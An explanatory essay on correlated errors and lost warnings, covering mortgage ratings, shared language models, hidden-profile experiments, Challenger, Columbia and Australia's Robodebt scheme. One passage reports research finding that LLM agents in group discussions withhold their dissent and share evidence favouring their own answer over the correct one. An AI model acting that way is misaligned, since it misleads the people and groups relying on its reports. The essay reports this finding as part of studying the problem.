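Many people can rely on the same wrong assumption in a statistical model, even though a model, unlike a person, doesn't become less careful when a colleague is also watching. This happened with American mortgages before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them in layers. Losses hit the lowest layer first, so investors in the top layer lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimated the risk and gave many top layers AAA, their highest grade.

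A simplified example shows how much the estimate depends on whether loans default together. Take 100 loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and a top layer that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 0.08 per cent. Now suppose that house prices fall across the country one time in ten. Borrowers then default 37 per cent of the time, and otherwise 7 per cent of the time. The average is still 10 per cent:

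0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.10.

But the top layer is almost certain to lose money whenever prices fall, so its risk is now about 10 per cent, more than a hundred times the first figure. Someone who checked each loan's average risk would find nothing wrong.

The agencies' models relied heavily on data from decades in which house prices had not fallen nationwide. Banks also bundled the middling layers of many securities into new securities, and the agencies rated much of the result AAA as well. Those ratings depended even more on the assumption that borrowers in different places would not default together. When prices fell in much of the country, borrowers in many places defaulted together. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up.

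Before the crisis, the checks on a security were less independent than an investor might have thought. They included the bank that assembled it, one or two rating agencies and the other professional investors who were buying it. But many of those investors relied on the ratings, and others used models with similar assumptions about how defaults were related. Banks also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and many loans were riskier than their paperwork suggested. But even an honest agency with accurate data on every loan would have rated securities too highly if it had underestimated how likely the loans were to default together.

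### One algorithm for everyone

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, which they called algorithmic monoculture. According to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they found that the organisations can end up collectively worse off even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each of them has.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same applicants, and a shared algorithm ranks them more accurately than either firm's own recruiter. Each firm may do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the firm that chooses second hires the applicant it ranked second, and nobody separately assesses the people it ranked too low. Losing that separate assessment can outweigh the gain in accuracy, so the two firms may hire worse people than their recruiters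 would have found.

A shared model can also cause many errors at once, even if it reduces the average number of errors. Suppose ten counties in one valley each have a dam at risk. Their own engineers would each miss the danger 15 per cent of the time, independently of one another, while a shared model would miss it 10 per cent of the time. The model lowers the expected number of misses from 1.5 to 1. But if it is wrong about all ten dams at once, no county has evacuated and none has buses or hospital beds ready for its neighbours. With independent engineers, the chance of ten misses in one storm is below one in a hundred million. Each county has a good reason to buy the model, but none is responsible for assessing the risk of all ten relying on it.

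Philosophers have questioned whether monoculture is as bad as critics suggest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on the analogy with farming, where planting a single crop risks losing the whole harvest. It also casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected by every decision-maker, for instance every employer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated that situation with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent received none. This does not show that the models were wrong to reject those people, because 20 careful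 recruiters would also all reject someone unqualified.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that two models both got wrong, so that shared correct answers would not count as agreement. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Progress in AI therefore may not make models better at catching one another's errors.

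Comparing models with random guessing overstates their excess agreement, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral way to measure this excess, because the result depends on what one assumes independent models would do and on which models and questions one includes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to allow for difficulty. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To express how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If *n* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

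*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar models one added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Differences in question difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of that shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli sorted the questions. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a sentence that seems easy to people may be hard for a model. Some answers counted as errors were minority readings of ambiguous sentences, so the figures may not apply to questions with a definite answer.

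In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, though that figure may be too high if it counts questions that only one model missed as perfect agreement. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

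The vote beat the typical model, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. Proprietary models averaged 80.4 per cent and open ones 71.6. An organisation that does not know which model is best could therefore still gain from a vote. The vote fell short of the best model partly because weaker models' votes counted equally, which would be a problem even if the models' errors were independent.

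Forecasts about real events are closer to the decision about the dam. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model trading in a simulated prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was slightly less accurate than one copy working alone.

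Different models can still correct one another when their wrong answers vary. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve problems separately. Liu then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions that one of the models had written. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this picked the right answer 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for the most common answer among the 12 solutions. No selection method could have done better, because none of the 12 solutions to the remaining problems was correct.

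Liu also measured how often all four models agreed on the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 3 per cent of graduate-level science questions and 14 per cent of questions in a broad test of knowledge. Models that fail on a hard mathematics problem usually give different answers, because many wrong answers are possible. "Should we evacuate?" has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree. A county that wants several models to check one another would learn more by asking each for a water level, a seepage rate and a time of failure than by asking for a yes or no.

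### When everyone agrees

If voters may share a source of error, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissenter. In *When Consensus Acquits*, the political scientist Torun Dewan uses this idea to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law. According to the Talmud, if every judge voted to convict in a capital case, the accused went free. Dewan argues that the rule protected defendants from a ruler who had bribed or threatened the whole court. Such a court would always convict unanimously, while an honest court would usually have at least one dissenter.

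Take five judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time and vote independently. A four-to-one vote to convict multiplies the odds of guilt by 4^3, or 64, and a unanimous vote multiplies them by 4^5, or 1,024. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone controls the court and makes it convict whatever the truth. A unanimous vote then multiplies the odds by only

(0.95 × 0.8^5 + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.2^5 + 0.05) ≈ 7.

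The four-to-one vote is still worth 64, because a controlled court would never produce a dissenter. In this example, the unanimous vote is the weaker evidence if the chance of control is above about 0.5 per cent.

Dewan assumes that a controlled court's verdict is unrelated to guilt. A committee that follows one expert is a less extreme case, because the expert is usually right. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all five judges are copying one person who is right 80 per cent of the time, a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by about 34, which is much more than 7 but still less than 64.

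Language models fit this pattern less neatly. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9 per cent of those. On the rest, the majority was right about 63 per cent of the time. Agreement was therefore still a good sign, but 90.9 per cent is well below the 99.99 per cent that independence would imply. In Dewan's court, one dissent proves that nobody controls the judges, but one dissenting model does not show that the other eight answered independently.

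On hard questions, unanimous answers can be wrong more often than right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined unanimous answers from language models on medical questions. On three standard tests, between 13 and 22 per cent of them were wrong. On a test designed for specialists, the models agreed unanimously on 29 per cent of the questions, and 79 per cent of those answers were wrong. Some of the models were small, so stronger ones would probably do better.

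The same experiments tried two ways of challenging a consensus. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them documents that supported a different answer worked better. On the three standard tests, this overturned 14 to 27 per cent of the wrong answers and 3 to 6 per cent of the right ones, though the models still kept most of their wrong answers. This suggests that a dam committee that agrees too easily should send someone to look for the crack rather than ask a member to argue that there might be one.

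## How warnings fail to reach the person who decides

If the dam committee sends someone to look for a crack, the inspection helps only if the official learns the result. Suppose a technician finds muddy water seeping from the foot of the dam and tells a supervisor, who tells the county engineer, who tells the emergency manager, who tells the official. If the probability that a warning is passed on is 0.8 at each of these four handovers, it reaches her 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent, of the time, so most warnings can be lost without anyone being especially careless. Raising the probability to 0.95 at every handover would increase the share that reaches her to 81 per cent. Keeping it at 0.8 but cutting the chain to two handovers would increase the share to 64 per cent.

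The official may also read too much into hearing nothing. Suppose one storm in ten damages the dam and the technician always notices. If no warning arrives, the chance of damage is still

(0.1 × 0.59) / (0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06,

so silence has lowered it only from 10 per cent to about 6.

People can also drop the doubts from a warning when they summarize it for the next person. The technician's "muddy seepage, may be getting worse" might become "some seepage, engineers looking at it" and then "no open issues", although each person thought their summary was fair. Sometimes nobody reads a written warning, as happened with an analyst's note before the 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

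### Facts that only one person knows

The county could try to avoid the chain by putting everyone who knows something in one room. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether people in such a group share what they know. They used a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option and the group can find the best one only by combining facts that members hold separately.

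In one experiment, 228 students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had four bad points, but candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. The students read about the candidates alone and then met in groups of four. In 18 groups, every member had read all the points about every candidate, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member had read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. The four members together still knew all eight good points, yet only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

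The experimenters had told the students that their colleagues might have different information. But discussion did little to correct the bias. In the groups whose facts most favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent. All seven groups that chose A despite the split in information included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by chance. If each of the four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4), while a fact that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a similar experiment about a teaching award, in which only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the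 quality of the decision.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which all members of a group receive some facts and only individual members receive others. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), the groups discussed substantially more shared than unique information, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Researchers deliberately make the shared facts misleading in these experiments. In many real committees the shared facts point to the right answer, so the experiments show how groups fail when shared facts mislead them, but not how often this happens.

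### Language models with split information

Groups of language models fail on hidden profiles too. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such decisions. In one of them, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels and a bridge, that East Town has a shelter and a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each have half of the information that a burning truck is blocking the tunnel. The group must combine these facts to see that it should take the driveway to North Hill.

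Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to people and to GPT-4.1:

| | Right before discussion, with facts split | Right after discussion | Right alone, with every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Averaged over 15 models, groups scored 30.1 per cent on the full set of tasks, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had every fact. Groups using the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 per cent. The models could use the missing facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues put everything each agent knew into its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent. Telling the agents to share everything worked less well, raising accuracy to 46.7 per cent on the three original tasks.

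Newer models have the same problem. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 89.7 per cent of the time on HiddenBench when it had every fact. After reading a group's full discussion, it was right only 25.6 per cent of the time, less often than with no notes (35.9 per cent). A text search found only 1.7 per cent of the private facts stated in full, though such a search can miss paraphrases.

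Imel and colleagues also examined final decision-makers that see only a shortened record. Keeping the facts most relevant to the decision let misleading facts through, because those were relevant too. Keeping the facts that the fewest agents had mentioned was no better on average than keeping facts at random. The deciding model also gave extra weight to facts with more agents' names attached, even though those agents had simply received the same fact. When the widely known facts were misleading, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8 to 97.2 per cent, but it made one of the other models less accurate when those facts were helpful.

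Agents can also hide disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told their group with what they answered in a separate, private query. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Let *γ* be the net rate at which agents that see dissent move from the wrong answer to the right one. In each round, a small minority with the right answer grows by a factor of

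1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority can therefore win the others over only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is about 55 per cent. If agents always adopted the answer they had stated (*a* = 1), it would fall to 37.5 per cent.

In tests of nine language models, discussion generally helped less the further a group was above its limit, though this was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Models that reasoned before answering withheld dissent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence for the correct one. Stasser and Titus had described the same preference for supporting evidence in people.

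### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how NASA approved the launch. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, certified them to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Those managers ranked below Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA's headquarters.

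Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them seal too slowly. During the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, hot gas had passed the first O-ring and blackened the grease behind it. In a bench test at 75°F, an O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

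On a conference call the evening before the Challenger launch, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F, which weakened his case. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers most opposed to launching, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

Better evidence was available that night, but according to the Rogers Commission, managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

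Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, disputed Thiokol's reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch.

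Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the data were compatible with any chance of failure between 1 and 40 per cent. Nobody could then prove that the launch was safe or that it was unsafe, so it would be stopped if Thiokol had to prove safety and would go ahead if Thiokol had to prove danger.

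When Thiokol read out its new recommendation, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Soon afterwards, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At about five in the morning, they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. Hindsight may have influenced his answer, since seven people had died by then, but the Commission also thought a launch highly unlikely if the people in charge had known all the facts.

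Earlier warnings had also lost detail or failed to arrive on their way up. In February 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed analysis that named cold as a factor in the leaks. The top-level review 13 days later mentioned the damage only once, as acceptable, and did not mention temperature. That July, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for every flight that followed. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error.

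### Habit, pressure or groupthink

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had come to accept the damage through what she called the normalization of deviance. People notice a departure from what they expected, find a technical reason to accept it and treat it as normal the next time, so each further departure looks small. On her account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure, finding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Other writers cite groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group valuing agreement so much that they suppress doubts and stop weighing alternatives realistically.

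The history of the O-rings supports Vaughan, because pressure on a single evening cannot explain decisions made over several years. NASA originally expected no erosion. When it appeared, engineers worked out how much material an O-ring could lose and still seal, and managers accepted damage within that margin. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

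Vaughan's account is weaker at explaining why Thiokol withdrew its recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's engineers had not come to see extreme cold as normal, and their managers overruled them within about half an hour of leaving the call. Jerald Mason, the senior manager who had told Lund to put on his management hat, denied that Marshall's remarks made much difference to him, and cited tests in which O-rings sealed even with large pieces cut out. But Lund said the remarks had made him wonder what he had missed, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching. Vaughan's account may better explain why Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation, since they wanted numbers, as they would have at any review, and Boisjoly had none.

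Groupthink fits the evidence least well. The people on the call were at three sites and worked for two organisations, and the dissenters argued openly. The silence after Reinartz's question does resemble what Janis described, but Boisjoly gave a simpler reason for giving up. He said he had made his case and accepted that managers were entitled to decide.

### Columbia's missing photographs

A similar failure under different managers 17 years later suggests that the pressure of one evening was not the main cause. In January 2003, a piece of foam about half a metre long broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2013). The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board.

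A day after launch, analysts e-mailed a report and video clips of the strike to people across NASA and its contractors, but attempts to find out how bad the damage was failed. According to the investigation board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers and managers made three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, and there were at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that the leader of the mission management team knew of none of the three requests. NASA withdrew one of them, and a senior official turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help.

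In remarks published by SpaceRef, a NASA official explained that the agency could obtain images only by showing that they were urgent, and had no basis for judging whether they were. The images could have provided that basis. As in 1986, people who suspected a danger had to establish it before anyone would act, though this time they wanted a photograph rather than a delayed launch.

Managers also seem to have normalized foam strikes. They thought this one so trivial that nobody told the astronauts about it for a week, CBS News reported, although no larger piece of foam had ever hit a shuttle. The case therefore substantially resembles Challenger, but the Columbia investigators knew the earlier case well and may have been quick to see parallels.

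NASA had only to wait for warmer weather to save Challenger's crew, but it is less clear that better communication would have saved Columbia's. Furniss reported during the Columbia investigation that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. According to CBS News, Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, said NASA could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew if it had learned early enough how severe the damage was.

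### Whether one accountable person would have done better

Much of this could have happened without any diffusion of responsibility. Aldrich and Moore were already accountable for Challenger's launch, and neither would have learned about the O-rings by being put in sole charge. Language models have no careers to protect and face no inquiry, yet groups of them also leave out facts that only one agent holds. In Li and colleagues' experiment, even people given every fact were wrong about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for groups that had to pool their facts. Splitting the information therefore accounts for only about a third of the groups' errors.

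Diffusion of responsibility plays a part when somebody could pass on a warning but doesn't, partly because other people share the job. Some of what happened before the 1986 Challenger launch looks like this. Hardy relied on Thiokol to object if the launch was unsafe, and Thiokol's managers changed their advice after Hardy and Mulloy objected to it. The agreement between the two sides then reassured Lucas. He spoke to Aldrich and Moore before the launch without mentioning the O-rings, and later told the Commission that he was not in the reporting channel.

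But Lucas also said he believed the matter was settled, and someone who thinks a problem has gone away has little reason to report it. His testimony doesn't show which reason mattered more. Responsibility for the most important omission was not diffuse, because Reinartz told the Commission that he was the one who decided not to take the engineers' concerns to Aldrich. An official solely in charge of a dam would be just as badly informed if her chief engineer decided that an argument about a crack was over and didn't tell her about it.

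## When following the procedure replaces judging the case

An official who does hear about a crack in a dam may still not order an evacuation, because the county's plan requires one only when the water reaches 212 metres and tonight's reading is 211.6. She may think the plan is wrong. But she can defend herself at an inquiry by saying she followed it, even if the dam fails, whereas if she evacuates people and the dam holds, she has to explain why she departed from the plan.

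### When a self-protecting official obeys a bad rule

Suppose again that a miss is 99 times as bad for the town as a false alarm, so that people should leave if the chance of failure is above 1 per cent. If there were no plan and the county blamed the official in proportion to the harm, a miss might cost her 99 points of career and reputation, and a false alarm 1 point. She would then use the right threshold even if she cared only about herself. The plan changes both numbers, because it removes most of the blame for a miss and adds to the blame for a false alarm. Her payoffs might become:

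| | Dam holds | Dam fails |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the plan and people stay | 0 | −10 |
| She departs from the plan and people leave | −2 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of failure, her expected loss is 10*p* if she follows the plan and 2(1 − *p*) if she departs from it. She protects herself best by following the plan unless *p* is above 2/(2 + 10), or about 17 per cent. At any estimate between 1 and 17 per cent, such as 3 per cent, she believes that people should leave but protects herself best by letting them stay. If following the plan protected her completely, she would never have a selfish reason to depart from it.

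Her threshold depends on the ratio between the two penalties, not their size. If a county cut both to a tenth of what they would be without a plan, to 9.9 points and 0.1, the threshold would stay at 1 per cent. The county can therefore spare officials from ruin without making them timid, as long as it is equally lenient with those who depart from the plan for a good reason.

Most officials also care about the people in the valley, which would lower the threshold. An official who sincerely trusts the plan will behave just like one who follows it to avoid blame, so researchers who want to know how common self-protection is have mostly had to ask officials about their motives.

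### How often managers protect themselves

Psychologists call a decision defensive when someone chooses an option that protects them personally over the one they think is best for the organisation. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half were defensive.

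The administration had about 20,000 managers, and each level forwarded the invitation to the next. Artinger and colleagues think this makes their figures too low, since managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it. But managers fed up with a defensive workplace may have been more willing to reply, which would make the figures too high.

The survey is better evidence that managers protect themselves than that they use rules to avoid responsibility. Of the examples managers gave, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict and 19 per cent about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a disruptive senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, and parts of the service stalled for 16 months. Few managers mentioned legal consequences, so for many officials the risk in departing from a procedure may be an argument with the boss rather than a hearing.

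Managers whose teams responded to mistakes by looking for a culprit reported more defensive decisions. The correlation was moderate (0.31) and does not establish a cause, because both measures came from the same questionnaire. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) tested cause more directly by giving 315 managers imaginary scenarios. Managers decided more defensively when people could not safely admit mistakes and the leader also seemed inauthentic, but an authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. The researchers also valued the opportunities lost to defensive decisions at 10.8 per cent of the organisation's annual revenue, which they call a first estimate.

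Officials can also protect themselves by doing nothing. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis use the title term to include inaction caused by officials' fear of personal losses. They point out that administrative law has concentrated on a different problem, officials who act for the wrong interests.

### Accountability sinks

A procedure can protect a whole organisation in much the same way. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies calls such arrangements accountability sinks. The bookseller AbeBooks describes them as systems that delegate decisions to a complex rule book or set of standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. A Working Library, a site about books and work, retells one of Davies's examples. A hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff, and a guest later arrives to find no room ready. The clerk can offer a voucher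 but cannot hire cleaners, and the guest cannot reach the executive. Davies thinks a sink works only if it breaks the link between the people a decision affects and the people who could change it.

He also proposes a "fundamental law", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why shouting at the clerk is pointless, but it excuses too much, because a clerk who cannot change a policy can often report that it is failing, and can be blamed for keeping quiet. The idea of a sink is also broad enough to cover a benefits officer who has no power to pay a friend extra, which most people would call honest administration.

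A sink doesn't destroy responsibility either. Somebody cut the cleaning staff, and an investigator with the power to demand documents could find out who. An Australian welfare scheme shows how long a sink can last before an investigator identifies the people responsible.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

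Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers that often covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which made the payments, had long compared these figures with what recipients had reported. In about 20,000 cases a year, a staff member then opened the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

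Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal staff time. The department wrote to each recipient, telling them to explain online why the income they had reported differed from their employer's figure. If the recipient gave no explanation that the department accepted, the computer divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had listed, often the whole year, and treated the average as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

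A worked example shows how this could create a debt from nothing. Under the income test for a single jobseeker, as set out by the Parliament of Australia, payments fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and then spends 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She reports all this correctly and owes nothing. The computer spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, at $500 each, and calculates that every benefit payment was too high by

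$75 + 0.60 × ($500 − $254) = $222.60.

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $2,893.80. The scheme also added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings it to about $3,183.

Averaging could also miss real overpayments. If someone on benefits all year hid $2,600 earned in a single fortnight, the average would be $100 a fortnight. That is below the $104 at which payments start to fall, so the calculation would find no debt.

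The woman in the example resembles a real person, Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a financial year and then claimed a student payment for the other half. DHS demanded $2,754 from her. After she sued, it recalculated the overpayment as $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2019), which represented her. Cases like hers were predictable. Peter Whiteford's analysis for the Royal Commission, which he summarised in an article republished by Austaxpolicy, found that only about 5 per cent of people with earnings on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year, and under 3 per cent of those on youth payments did.

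Averaging would have done less harm if DHS had still had to find evidence of a debt. Robodebt instead required recipients to disprove one, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so DHS could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the side that had to prove its case lost when it lacked evidence.

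### Who knew, and who answered for it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. SBS reported that a former director there called the advice "black and white". At DHS, assistant director Tenille Collins objected that nobody had tested the proposal with legal or outside experts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that her colleague Jason Ryman shared her reservations but felt he had no time.

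A briefing to ministers in February 2015 still said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation would be needed and did not mention averaging.

After newspapers widely reported false debts, DSS obtained a second opinion in 2017 from one of its own lawyers, who approved averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, saw both opinions but still reported that the scheme's business rules accurately reflected the legislation. Ministers then used his report to answer critics. When outside solicitors concluded in 2018 that averaging was not permissible, their advice stayed in draft. Members of an appeals tribunal also set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income until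 the government's most senior legal adviser rejected the practice in September 2019.

Each of these checks could have stopped Robodebt, but each either gave somebody another reason to continue or left the general rule unchanged. For four years, the scheme fitted Davies's description of an accountability sink well. Recipients couldn't tell from their notices how DHS had calculated the debt, and a successful appeal changed nothing for the next person. That protection from accountability did not last once a royal commission could compel testimony. The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS, says the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026.

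Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but reversed that decision in 2025, as Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme* explains. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials about averaging in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corruption. They referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions would not have been admissible in a criminal court.

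One of the four was Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The proposal was one of 51 in his budget submission. Ministers worked mainly from short summaries by the finance department, and a checklist stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he was expected to rely on that advice and had not been dishonest in doing so. This reasonably answers the question of corruption, but it also means that a minister who followed the Cabinet process was protected when the result was bad, as in the payoff table, and that nobody in Cabinet had to ask how the calculations worked.

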